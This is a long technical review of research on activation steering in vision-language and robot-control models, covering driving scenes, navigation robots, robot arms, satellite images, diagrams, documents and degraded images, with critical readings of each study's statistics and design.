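The images come from CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same street twice with a single difference. The researchers used it to isolate four concepts:

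- Presence: whether there is a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel, ahead.
- Count: how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four.
- Spatial relationship: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on.
- Orientation: whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right.

Each possible answer has 500 rendered images at each distance, mostly from 5 to 50 metres. Since matching images differ only in the concept, confounds such as clutter should largely cancel.

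They then trained linear probes at every layer. Some entries of an activation vary much more than others, so they first standardised each one:

h̃ = (h − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry over the training images. Steering acts on the original activations, so the probe's weights w need converting:

v = (w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

The probe's score is w·h̃, which equals (w/σ)·h minus a constant. Dividing w by σ therefore gives the same probe's weights on the original activations, which is the usual probe direction. Multiplying by σ is also reasonable, because it reproduces a step along w in the standardised space. If w = (1, 1) and σ = (10, 1), dividing gives (0.1, 1) and multiplying gives (10, 1). Both directions raise the probe's score, but the cosine between them is only 0.2. Theodoridis and colleagues report only the division, which puts most of the steering vector's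 size into entries that vary little between the simulated images.

To test the vectors, they asked each model to describe an image briefly, then repeated the request with steering. At the first layer of the language model they steered only the image tokens. For spatial relationships they also steered later layers, where they included the last token of the prompt. They tried five strengths on each image and counted a success if at least one of them changed the concept as intended and left the rest of the description accurate. Each test used 50 images at the closest distance, minus those where the unsteered description did not mention the concept. These are the success rates, in per cent:

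| Model | Pedestrian present | Barrel present | Number of pedestrians | Number of barrels | Truck's blinker | Pedestrian's side of road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 60 | 77 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 | 100 | 74 | 71 | 97 | 100 |
| VST, supervised training only | 100 | 100 | 98 | 71 | 97 | 100 |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 100 | 100 | 78 | 64 | 100 | 88 |
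| DriveFusionQA | 100 | 100 (5 of 5) | 8 (3 of 38) | 0 (0 of 5) | 88 (15 of 17) | 100 |

Orientation is missing because steering did not have the expected effect on it. This is unsurprising, since the probes could barely distinguish left from right in most layers.

The high rates for the other concepts are partly due to the scoring, which counts a success at any of five strengths. If an arbitrary vector had an independent 20% chance of producing the intended change at each strength, it would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Theodoridis and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from the five attempts. A car would also have to use a single strength, chosen before the right answer was known.

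Steering also had side effects in some of the published examples, and such errors matter more in driving than in image captioning. When steering removed a pedestrian from Ovis2.5's description of a country road, the stop sign in the original description became a yield sign. In another example, one traffic barrel became a pair of traffic cones.

As with the colour vectors built from drawings, a vector succeeds here if it makes the model misdescribe the image. A useful vector would have to correct mistakes, and it might correct some. InternVL3.5 answered the question about blinkers correctly only 50% of the time at 5 metres, no better than guessing, although a probe on its last layer was 99.9% accurate. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, because the model has the information but doesn't use it. In a perceptual failure, a linear probe can't find the information either.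 But a fixed vector for "right blinker" pushes the model's answer towards "right" for every image. It could improve accuracy only if the model leaned too far towards "left" and still ranked the images fairly well, as MedGemma did with pneumonia.

The researchers left most settings unexplored. They generally steered the earliest layer where the probe was accurate and did not search for the best layer or tokens. They also did not steer the image encoder or the projector. For driving, the lack of tests at longer distances matters more, because a car at 50 km/h covers five metres in 0.36 seconds. Probe accuracy fell with distance, so steering may well be less reliable at the distances where a warning would be most useful.

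### From simulated streets to real photographs

Theodoridis and colleagues tested their probes, but none of their steering vectors, on images from another source. They trained the probes on CARLA images and tested them on real photographs from the driving dataset nuScenes that show pedestrians about 5 metres away. The probes detected whether a pedestrian was present with 82% to 98% accuracy on 168 photographs, and counted pedestrians with 62% to 90% accuracy on 52 photographs. The models therefore seem to represent these two concepts similarly in simulated and real scenes.

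A probe's accuracy on real photographs does not show that steering would work on them, because a direction can transfer well for reading a concept and still fail to steer, even on the images it came from. DriveFusionQA's probe counted pedestrians in real photographs with 83% accuracy, but steering with directions from the same kind of probe changed the model's count in only 3 of 38 simulated scenes. VST has the same architecture and responded well to steering, so DriveFusionQA's fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the count in its activations and its answers. However, the models also received different prompts, and DriveFusionQA often gave stock replies such as "The car is driving forward slowly".

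### Making a navigation model reason before it acts

A navigation model takes an instruction, such as "go down the hall and stop by the window", and the images its camera has taken so far, and outputs moves (forward, left, right or stop). One such model, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector that makes AwareVLN do this more often.

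They ran AwareVLN in a simulator with the ordinary camera it was designed for, and recorded activations at the first output token. The vector d is the mean activation over calls in which the model reasoned minus the mean over calls in which it acted directly. They added αd to the activations at that token in a single layer. They did not scale d to length 1, so α = 1 adds the full average difference.

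Next they replaced the simulated camera with a fisheye lens mounted closer to the floor, to match the camera on their real robot. The positions, instructions and histories stayed the same. This is a well-designed test, because only the images changed. With the new camera, the share of calls in which AwareVLN reasoned fell from 12% to 3%. Steering on 306 decisions reversed the drop:

| Steering strength α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
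|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning rate with the vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning rate with random vectors | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The effect is much too large to be chance, and the random vectors rule out the explanation that just any disturbance makes the model reason. The vector is transferred in the strict sense, but there is no transfer ratio because nobody built a vector from fisheye images for comparison.

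The vector overrides the model's usual behaviour more than it restores it. With its ordinary camera, AwareVLN reasoned in 12% of calls, presumably not at random, and even the weakest steering setting produced a higher rate. At α = 4, the model reasons every time, whether or not the situation calls for it.

The result also fits the idea that vectors for wording transfer better than vectors for visual content. Steering the first output token mainly determines what kind of text follows, which may depend little on the lens. However, the researchers did not transfer a visual vector, such as one for "doorway", between the same two cameras for comparison.

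### Real-world trials, and what a second attempt might achieve

Makowski and colleagues then tried the vector on a real robot, in 8 scenes with 12 instructions. Each run started without steering. If the robot took a wrong turn without correcting it or got stuck in a loop, a human operator judged that the run had failed, and the researchers switched on steering at α = 3. Steering rescued 59.3% of the failed runs, which raised the success rate from 37.2% to 74.4%.

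The paper describes the test as "over 40 trials", and the percentages fit 43. If there were 43, 16 runs succeeded without steering and 27 failed, and 16 of those failures then succeeded with steering, for a total of 32 successes. The 74.4% success rate therefore includes the 16 runs that succeeded without steering, so it would have been at least 37.2% even if the vector had been useless. The design also can't show whether steering would have harmed runs that were going well.

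The important comparison is with a retry that has no steering, which the study does not report. If such a retry succeeds with probability r, the overall success rate is

0.372 + 0.628r

If a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, r is 0.372 and the total is 61%, so 23 of the 37 percentage points gained would come from the second chance. If retries succeed only 20% of the time, the total is 50%. If the model repeats its mistake, r is close to zero and nearly all of the gain comes from steering. Repeating the mistake is quite plausible for a robot stuck in a loop, but less so for one that took a wrong turn and might see the way back.

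With only 43 trials, the data don't clearly show that steering rescued more runs than fresh attempts would have. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 24% to 52% for success without steering, 60% to 85% for the combined rate and 41% to 75% for the rescue rate, so the intervals for success without steering and for rescue overlap. The true uncertainty is larger, because several trials took place in the same scenes.

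Steering also relies on the operator to recognise that the robot has gone wrong. Makowski and colleagues say that future work should find ways to trigger steering without a person. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried this for robot manipulation. Its method tracks one sparse autoencoder feature over time and steers only if the feature's recent pattern looks more like past failures than past successes. Success rates rose by about 10% in relative terms, which would raise a 50% success rate to 55%. But the method needs 24 labelled attempts at each new task, so the results do not show that steering transfers to a task without such data.

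### More reasoning does not mean better perception

The vector changes whether AwareVLN writes out its reasoning. The image tokens still come from the same encoder and the same distorted picture, so reasoning can't supply a doorway that the encoder missed. The navigation result therefore isn't evidence that steering helps a model make sense of unfamiliar images. In the 16 rescued runs, the model apparently had enough information but used it poorly. The 11 other failures could have had many causes, including poor perception.

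More reasoning doesn't guarantee better moves either. In simulation, Makowski and colleagues measured how often the steered model reasoned, but did not report whether the reasoning was correct or whether the robot reached its goal more often. The 27 failed real-world runs are therefore the only support for the claim that reasoning leads to success with the new camera.

In a separate experiment, the same team tried to influence the moves themselves by fixing the activations of neurons associated with words such as "forward" and "left" in another navigation model, DualVLN. Promoting "forward" over "turn" increased forward moves by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but reduced right turns by only 0.8%. Promoting "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8%. The changes were mostly in the intended direction, but they were uneven and came from only five episodes.

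### Robot arms: changing a movement and completing a task

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to control a robot, so it outputs movements instead of sentences. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered such models using value vectors, which are fixed vectors stored in the model's parameters. Part of each layer's update is a weighted sum of these vectors. The researchers looked up which words each vector makes more likely, picked a group related to "fast" or "slow", and set all the weights in that group to a chosen value. They did not use any images to find the directions.

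In simulation, the "fast" groups produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups. On a real robot arm, the "low" and "slow" groups worked as intended, while the "high" and "fast" groups and random value vectors had little effect. In the speed test, however, the robot carried out the unsteered movements, and the researchers only recorded the ones the steered model proposed. Häon and colleagues also found that a value vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so a vector for "up" in one setting may do something else in another.

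*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this unreliability. Without steering, a simulated robot picked up a wine bottle by its base in 28% of attempts. Value vectors meant to increase this rate lowered it to 3%, while the paper's own method raised it to 73%. That method uses a linear probe to estimate the feature of interest during each attempt, and adds just enough of the probe direction to move the estimate into the desired range.

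Buurmeijer and colleagues had similar success with a real robot. With steering, it picked up a full coffee mug by the handle in 74% of attempts, up from 14% without. When it had to choose between putting a banana or a metal fork in a blender, it chose the banana in all 50 attempts, up from 52%. But the probes were fitted to the unsteered robot's attempts at the same tasks, so these are in-domain results. Picking up the banana counted as success whether or not it ended up in the blender. Fifty successes out of 50 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, which would be unacceptable for many hazards. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee safety.

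*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that steering a robot's movement without feedback improves the target behaviour but often makes the robot fail its task. The paper's remedy is to train a controller with a reward for both that behaviour and task success.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered directly for task success. They built the steering by comparing successful and failed attempts at a task, then tested it in simulated kitchens whose layout, textures and lighting changed every time. For three robot models, a difference-of-means vector raised the average success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. COAST weakens many directions at once and largely preserves those characteristic of successful attempts. It raised the average success rate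 by 13 to 16 points when it applied the same adjustment at every step. A single vector may therefore be too simple to represent the difference between success and failure in varied scenes.

Miao and colleagues also moved COAST between tasks and report large gains, but some of these gains are impossible given the study's own baselines. For example, one task had an unsteered success rate of 80% and a reported gain of 67 points, which would put the steered rate above 100%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these gains are weak evidence of transfer.

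### Vectors against a turned camera or a noisy image

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of transfer in robot control. World action models predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. They build on video generators rather than vision-language models, so the evidence for vision-language steering is indirect. The researchers turned the camera, moved the gripper's starting position, or added random noise to the images. For each disturbance, they took the difference of means between normal and disturbed inputs in one task and used it as a steering vector in other tasks with the same disturbance.

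They also tested a feedback controller that measures how far the activation is from its target at each layer, and adjusts the push accordingly. The averages they publish include the task that supplied the vector. Leaving that task out gives these success rates for the model Cosmos-Policy, over 120 attempts at four other tasks:

| Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
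| Camera turned | 49.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Gripper moved | 65.0% | 62.5% | 75.8% |
| Noise in the images | 24.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |

The fixed vector transferred very well for noise but hardly at all for a turned camera or a moved gripper. In the original task, it had raised success from 33.3% to 43.3% with the turned camera and from 46.7% to 66.7% with the moved gripper. Each gain comes from only 30 attempts, but the weak transfer suggests that the vectors contained something specific to that task. This may be because noise affects the whole image in much the same way whatever the robot is doing, while the effect of a turned camera depends on where the objects are.

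The effect of steering depends as much on the model as on the disturbance. In LingBot-VA, the fixed vector meant to counter noise lowered the average success rate over all five tasks from 59% to 38%, and the feedback controller made little difference. Hong and colleagues had expected weak results because a linear classifier had difficulty separating normal from disturbed activations in that model. Across models and tasks, steering helped more where the two were easier to separate.

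This check could spare an engineer some failed experiments, but it requires normal and disturbed examples from the new setting. Hong and colleagues used it to choose groups of tasks in which transfer looked promising, so the results for Cosmos-Policy probably overstate how well a vector would work on a task picked at random. They know of no interpretable way to predict which tasks or environments share a usable direction, and had to analyse each setting separately. An engineer must also know in advance what will go wrong, since each vector comes from examples of the disturbance it is meant to counteract.

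## What is known about satellite images, documents and diagrams?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a steering vector on satellite or aerial images, whether the vector came from photographs or from satellite images. For documents there are two partial tests. One used passages of text rendered as clean images, and the other removed directions from the activations instead of adding them. Neither used scanned pages. In the one positive result for diagrams, vectors built from text-only problems slightly improved answers to maths and science questions with pictures.

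### How satellite images differ from photographs

Photographs usually show a few fairly large objects from the side, while satellite images show many small ones from above. A car in a satellite image appears as a rectangle a few pixels long, and only the roof of a house is visible.

The size of satellite images is a further difficulty. The models in the colour-swap experiments turned an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 256 image tokens, so each token covered 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose a satellite image measures 4,480 by 4,480 pixels and contains a ship 30 pixels long. If the software shrinks the image to 448 by 448 pixels, the ship becomes three pixels long and fills a small part of one token. If the software cuts the image into 100 tiles, the ship keeps its size, but it may be split between two tiles, and the model has 25,600 image tokens. A vector added to every image token would then act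 on 100 times as many tokens, most of them showing empty sea, so its strength may need retuning.

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that models fail on such images. The model's attention may spread over the whole scene and miss the relevant region, or it may reach the right region but the target is too small to recognise. A fixed vector is poorly suited to the first problem because the relevant region is in a different place in each image. The vector also can't supply the detail missing in the second.

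Satellite images also come from many sensors. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "image-level hallucination" for mistakes about the type, resolution or overall scene of an image. In one example, a model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings in a corner that showed farmland. A vector built to reduce invented objects in everyday photographs comes from data with hardly any errors of this kind.

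### How often models hallucinate on satellite images

The *RSHallu* benchmark has 2,023 questions, including many with a false premise, such as asking where the ship is when there is none. Experts scored 300 answers from each of seven models and judged 36% to 69% of them to be free of hallucination, depending on the model. mPLUG-Owl3, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 69%, and VHM, a model specialised in satellite images, scored 68%. But on questions about the type and resolution of the image, VHM scored 91% and mPLUG-Owl3 scored 17%. An automated check of the full benchmark found a similar gap (90% and 28%). The general model apparently lacks some knowledge of satellite images.

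Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 371 questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if at least two of three AI judges labelled it that way. Hallucination rates ranged from 47% to 61%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may be lower.

### Fixes that leave the activations alone

Both studies also tested remedies that need no training, and none of these edits activations. RADAR, the method from *Seeing Clearly without Training*, reads the model's attention to decide where to zoom in. For each region it computes

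relative attention = attention given the question / attention given a general request about the scene

A bright stadium might receive attention of 0.06 both with and without the question, a ratio of 1. A small jetty that receives 0.02 with the question and 0.01 without it has a ratio of 2, so RADAR crops the image around the jetty. It then repeats the procedure inside the crop, and the model answers from the full image and the crop together. If attention is too spread out to identify a region, RADAR does not crop the image.

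RADAR reduced the hallucination rate of GeoZero, a model for satellite images, from 49.9% to 38.8%, or about 41 fewer hallucinated answers out of 371. Average accuracy on three other benchmarks rose from 45.6% to 47.4%. On one of them, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 50.5% for colours and from 15.7% to 20.5% for counting. More pixels per object should help with both kinds of question.

Zhou and colleagues tried two approaches. One changes the model's scores for the next word by mixing in the scores that certain earlier layers would have given:

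final score = (1 − r) × last layer's score + r × earlier layers' score

They had noticed a case in which the correct answer, "No", was ahead in several earlier layers and "Yes" overtook it only at the end. The other approach changes the prompt. A warning tells the model that the question may mention things the image does not show, and a separate step has the model describe the whole scene before it answers. The automated checker gave these results:

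| Fix | What it changes | Model | Answers free of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in earlier layers | Word scores | GeoChat | 40.5% → 43.1% |
| Mixing in earlier layers | Word scores | VHM | 61.0% → 62.5% |
| Mixing in earlier layers | Word scores | LLaVA-1.5 | 49.7% → 50.4% |
| Warning | Prompt | VHM | 60.6% → 65.7% |
| Warning | Prompt | Qwen2-VL | 70.4% → 74.6% |
| Warning and description | Prompt | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.1% → 60.9% |

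In the last row, the rate for LLaVA-1.5 rose by 10.8 percentage points, a relative improvement of 21.63%. The abstract of *RSHallu* incorrectly gives the largest gain as 21.63 percentage points.

A sentence of warning therefore did more than the change to the word scores, and any steering vector for satellite images should have to outperform it. Zhou and colleagues adapted a method that was developed on ordinary images and favoured shallower layers. On satellite images, only layers 29 to 31 helped, and layers 21 to 28 made hallucination worse. They did not repeat the comparison on photographs, but the result suggests that a layer chosen on photographs may be wrong for satellite images even if the direction is right.

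Sparse autoencoder features could be a starting point for an in-domain vector. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) extracted such features from models that summarise satellite data as lists of numbers. For one model, 88% of the features matched at most one of 20 concept groups, and most matched none. The researchers used the features for inspection and did not steer a vision-language model with them.

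### Diagrams: reasoning vectors built from text

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) starts from the observation that a vision-language model can reason worse than the language model inside it did before anyone trained it on images. The study tries to restore some of that ability with a vector. The researchers ran the original language model on a text problem with worked reasoning and the answer, then on the same problem with the answer alone. They subtracted the activations at the answer's tokens and averaged over the problems:

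v = average of [h(question, reasoning, answer) − h(question, answer)]

They started from 500 problems per source and kept those the model had answered correctly. The vector for the MathVista and MathVision benchmarks came from school maths problems in words, and the one for ScienceQA from common-sense questions. They added it to one layer of the vision-language model at a strength of 1 as the model wrote its answer. These are the accuracies without steering, with a random vector of the same length, and with the reasoning vector, in per cent:

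| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-VL: none / random / reasoning | InternVL2.5: none / random / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 | 68.5 / 68.2 / 69.1 | 62.8 / 62.6 / 64.0 |
| MathVision | 304 | 25.0 / 25.0 / 26.6 | 22.7 / 22.8 / 25.0 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 87.8 / 87.8 / 88.1 | 96.5 / 96.3 / 96.8 |
| Average of all six benchmarks | | 66.6 / 66.4 / 68.3 | 67.8 / 66.1 / 69.0 |

The averages in the last row include three benchmarks that have no images. On the three with images, the average gain is about 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.3 for InternVL2.5. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain of 1.45 points runs from 0.45 to 2.45, but it covers both models and all six benchmarks together. There is no separate interval for questions with images. Some of the gains on those questions are tiny. On MathVision, one model answers five more questions correctly and the other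 seven more.

Still, all six results with images improved, and the random vectors changed none of them by more than 0.3 points, so the vector's direction seems to matter. The researchers chose the layer separately for each benchmark, using 100 of its training examples, so the method was partly tuned to the benchmarks it was tested on.

They also built vectors from the vision-language models themselves, once from text problems and once from MathVision's own problems with their images (the in-domain vector). Dividing the text vector's gain by the in-domain vector's gain gives a rough measure of transfer. On MathVision, the text vector raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 0.7 points and the in-domain vector raised it by 1.0, a ratio of about 0.7. For InternVL2.5, the gains were 0.7 and 2.0, a ratio of about 0.35. These gains amount to only two and three extra correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL, and two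 and six for InternVL2.5, so neither ratio is strong evidence.

In one published example, a model was asked how many different totals two arrows can score on a target marked 6, 3, 2 and 0. It read the same four numbers with and without such a vector. Without steering, it overlooked 2 + 2 and 0 + 0 and answered 7, but with steering it correctly answered 9. According to the study, the method can't directly correct errors of perception. Like the text-derived vectors for spatial questions and counting, this one needed no images to build.

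MathVision mixes charts, geometry and other drawings, and the study does not report results by type of figure. The results could therefore come from a vector that helps a little with everything or from one that helps with geometry but not with bar charts.

### Documents: the two nearest tests

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the directions that models use when they read text in images. They took 315 everyday scenes with signs, labels or screens, painted over the text, and subtracted the activations for the altered image from those for the original. They then found the main directions p₁, …, p_N of these differences and removed them from the activations:

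h′ = h − Σ (h·pᵢ)pᵢ

This reduced accuracy at reading everyday scenes by 44 to 75 points in four models. Accuracy on infographics fell by 18 to 72 points, even though no infographics were used to find the directions. The models therefore seem to use some of the same directions to read a street sign and an infographic, which is the best evidence so far that anything found on photographs carries over to documents.

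There are several reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Each figure comes from the layer where removing the direction did the most harm, and that layer differed between image types. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it was layer 18 for everyday scenes and layer 4 for infographics. The 72-point fall occurred at layer 26, near the end of a smaller model. The published checks on that model's other abilities cover only layers 12 to 16, so they can't rule out that removal at layer 26 simply broke its output. Damaging an ability by deleting a direction is also easier than improving it by adding one. Steinberg and Gal warn that their results may not apply to dense documents, where text and layout are closely connected.

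Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested in-domain steering vectors in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL a passage as text and a conflicting passage as an image of text, and built vectors to make it follow the text. Without steering, the model favoured whichever passage came second. It followed the text 2.3 times as often as the image when the image came first, and the image 8 times as often as the text when the text came first. Steering pushed the model towards text in both orders. At the highest strength, it reduced the text-first imbalance from 8 to 4, but increased the image-first imbalance, where the model already relied on text too much, from 2.3 to 14.

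The same study found that image processing alone can change how readily a model accepts claims shown in images. With its usual processing, Qwen2.5-VL was slightly more likely to accept a claim that contradicted its own knowledge when the claim came as an image than as text. When Lee and colleagues divided the images into views of 336 by 336 pixels, as LLaVA does, it became less than half as likely to accept the claim from an image as from text. The smaller views may have made the words harder to read. Whatever the cause, a steering strength tuned with one way of dividing images may not suit another.

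### Would "trust the image more" help with a document?

Several steering methods push a model to rely more on the image. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) contrasts instructions to answer from the image with instructions to answer from the text. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts clear images and correct lists of objects with noisy images and wrong lists. For photographs, the aim is to make what the image shows outweigh what the model would guess from language. No published experiment seems to have taken such a vector from photographs and applied it to scanned documents, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding.

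When a stain covers part of the dose on a scanned prescription and the prompt includes the patient's records, the model can use the marks on the page, the surrounding words, the records, and its general knowledge of doses. Steering the model towards the image could help if the marks are legible and the model is replacing them with something more familiar. Models do make this kind of mistake. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that they read meaningful words in images correctly but fail on meaningless strings, and *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns that relying on language patterns becomes a liability with badly damaged historical documents.

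The same steering could do harm where the dose is illegible, because the records may then be the best evidence, and a model that relies on them less may invent a number from the stain. People also use context to read faint handwriting, and a vector that weakens the model's use of language might weaken its ability to do the same. Once the model has read the words on the page, their activations may also look much like those of prompt text. If so, steering away from text would also steer the model away from the document's contents. And if the document is wrong or forged, relying on it more is a mistake however well the model reads it.

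### The smallest useful experiments

A researcher could test transfer to satellite images by applying the VTI vectors for LLaVA-1.5 unchanged to the *RSHallu* questions. They could compare the results with those from no steering, the warning prompt, random vectors, and VTI vectors built from 50 captioned satellite images outside the benchmark. With 2,023 questions and about half the answers free of hallucination, each rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a difference of about three points would be detectable.

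For diagrams, the first step needs no new runs, because the reasoning-vector experiments already produced answers to MathVista's 1,000 questions with and without steering. Sorting those answers by type of figure would reveal a large gain or loss on one type, but not a small one. If steering switches 10% of answers between right and wrong, confirming a gain of 1.2 points takes roughly 2,800 questions of each type. Steering the model with a vector built from photographs on the same questions would test transfer between image domains, which the reasoning vectors don't test because they were built from text.

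Documents need a test that separates legible from illegible text. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable benchmark of degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, with labels for which parts remain readable. A researcher could build one "trust the image" vector from photographs and another from documents outside the benchmark, then apply each to the model as it reads a few hundred benchmark pages, with a prompt that sometimes contradicts the page. The test would mainly measure how often the model reads legible text correctly and how often it invents text where none is legible. A single accuracy score could hide a case where the photograph vector helps the model read legible text but also makes it invent more.

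## Do steering vectors hold up on degraded or adversarially perturbed images?

When mild blur, lens smudges or compression change a model's answers, steering can reverse some of those changes, but nobody seems to have measured how its effect varies as images get worse. Steering defences do well against deliberate perturbations when the attacker ignores the defence, but some lose most of their benefit when the attacker takes it into account.

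### What degradation does to the image tokens

An obstacle in front of the camera mainly changes the tokens for the patches it covers. Blur removes fine detail from the whole image, low light reduces contrast, and noise and heavy compression add patterns that were not in the scene. How much of this degradation reaches the language model depends on the encoder. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) describes one model whose image tokenizer (the part that turns the image into tokens) is sensitive to blur and another whose tokenizer is robust to it, so the same blur can be a much larger shift for one model than for another.

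*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on CLIP in which image features moved closer together as corruption got worse, both within and between classes. If the language model's activations do the same, a steering vector of fixed length becomes larger relative to the differences between images. A steering strength that suited clean photographs could then overwhelm the image information that remains in corrupted ones.

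A degraded image also gives the model less visual information, so the model fills in missing details with things that usually appear together. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) used a Gaussian blur of radius 30, which removes most fine detail but keeps the overall structure of the picture. A kitchen blurred this much may still look like a kitchen, and a model can guess that it contains a kettle. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that most models scored about as well on corrupted road images as on clean ones, while people did much worse. The models still gave plausible answers when the images were completely black, so their steady scores did not come from seeing the corrupted images well.

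Accuracy alone can hide the damage that image corruption does. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 types of corruption at five severity levels, and recorded the probability of every answer option. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. Some answers stayed correct with much weaker support, and some wrong answers became correct without strong support. The researchers chose the 849 questions partly because corruption changed three small models' answers to them, so the questions are not typical.

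### Steering on mildly altered images

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of steering under ordinary degradation in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*. They made changes to images that people would hardly notice, such as shifting the exposure by about half a stop, and looked for "answer flips", where the model's answer changes. With 15 altered versions of each physics question, they found a flip for 47.6% of questions in Qwen3-VL and 62.4% in Gemma 3. Larger commercial models flipped less often, at 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

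Their method, FlipDir, starts from pairs of clean and altered images that produced different answers. It subtracts the activations at the last token of the prompt and finds the eight main directions of the differences. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, steering weakens whatever part of the activation lies along them:

h′ = h − αUUᵀh

With α = 1, that part disappears. The method steers only when the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. It starts when the probabilities of the two most likely tokens differ by less than 0.3 and stops when they differ by more than 0.7.

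Jung and colleagues compared FlipDir with VTI, the fixed-vector method against hallucination, and with VCD, the decoding method that uses a noisy copy of the image. For each method, the table gives the percentage of clean images on which Qwen3-VL kept its original answer, followed by the percentage of flipped answers that returned to the original:

| Images and alteration | VTI | VCD | FlipDir |
|---|---|---|---|
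| Physics questions, exposure | 54.1 / 33.9 | 81.6 / 60.7 | 87.4 / 64.5 |
| Physics questions, JPEG compression | 54.1 / 38.5 | 82.3 / 55.6 | 87.2 / 66.3 |
| Robot scenes, smudged lens | 90.3 / 54.7 | 91.9 / 66.3 | 94.1 / 66.3 |
| Robot scenes, motion blur | 90.2 / 55.3 | 91.1 / 63.8 | 93.2 / 67.0 |
| Medical images, contrast and brightness | 45.8 / 39.3 | 71.4 / 59.8 | 79.7 / 54.5 |
| Medical images, defocus | 45.8 / 32.9 | 76.6 / 45.9 | 80.2 / 44.7 |

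VTI changed almost half of Qwen3-VL's answers to clean physics questions and more than half of its answers about clean medical images. VTI's steering strength may be part of the reason, because Jung and colleagues used its recommended settings on models it was not designed for. They chose FlipDir's layer and strength using separate images with the same kind of alteration, which gave it an advantage. The percentages also measure how often a method restores the model's original answer, even when that answer was wrong, and Gemma 3 answered only 47.8% of the clean physics questions correctly.

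VCD restored roughly as many answers as FlipDir in several rows, although it has no steering direction. This is probably because answers flip when the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. The gap between those tokens was below 0.3 in 93.0% of cases where the clean and altered images led to different next tokens, compared with 11.7% elsewhere. Almost any disturbance might reverse such a close decision. Steering along eight random directions would show how much of the recovery depends on the directions, but the study does not report this test.

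Some evidence suggests that the directions matter. Jung and colleagues score steering by the harmonic mean of three percentages: answers kept on clean images, answers kept on harmlessly altered images, and flipped answers recovered. When they took Gemma 3's directions from alterations that had not changed the answer, the score fell from 73.4 to 61.5 on robot scenes but only from 70.0 to 67.9 on medical images.

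They also tested directions from one dataset on another. In Qwen3-VL, directions built from robot photographs with a smudged lens scored 69.7 on slightly rotated medical images, compared with 70.7 for directions built from slightly rotated medical images. In Gemma 3, the scores were 60.5 and 64.2. The medical images include X-rays and CT scans, so this test comes closer than the radiology studies to showing that directions found on photographs work on medical images.

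This is still weak evidence of transfer. The layer and steering strength were chosen using the target images, and the unsteered model scores zero by definition, so any disturbance that flips some answers back will look like successful transfer. In Qwen3-VL, directions from medical images with altered contrast scored 60.9 on rotated medical images, lower than directions from robot photographs. The scores are also unstable. Jung and colleagues note that two sets of directions that agree to one part in a million can score several points apart, because so many of the decisions are close.

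### The missing severity curve

No published experiment seems to have measured how the effect of one fixed vector changes as the same images become more corrupted. Jung and colleagues used a single mild range for each alteration. The robot-control vector that worked well against noise was tested at only one noise level, and the fisheye-camera test changed the lens and viewpoint rather than the image quality. Sui and colleagues used five levels of corruption but did not steer. Steering also seems to be untested on partly hidden objects and very dark images.

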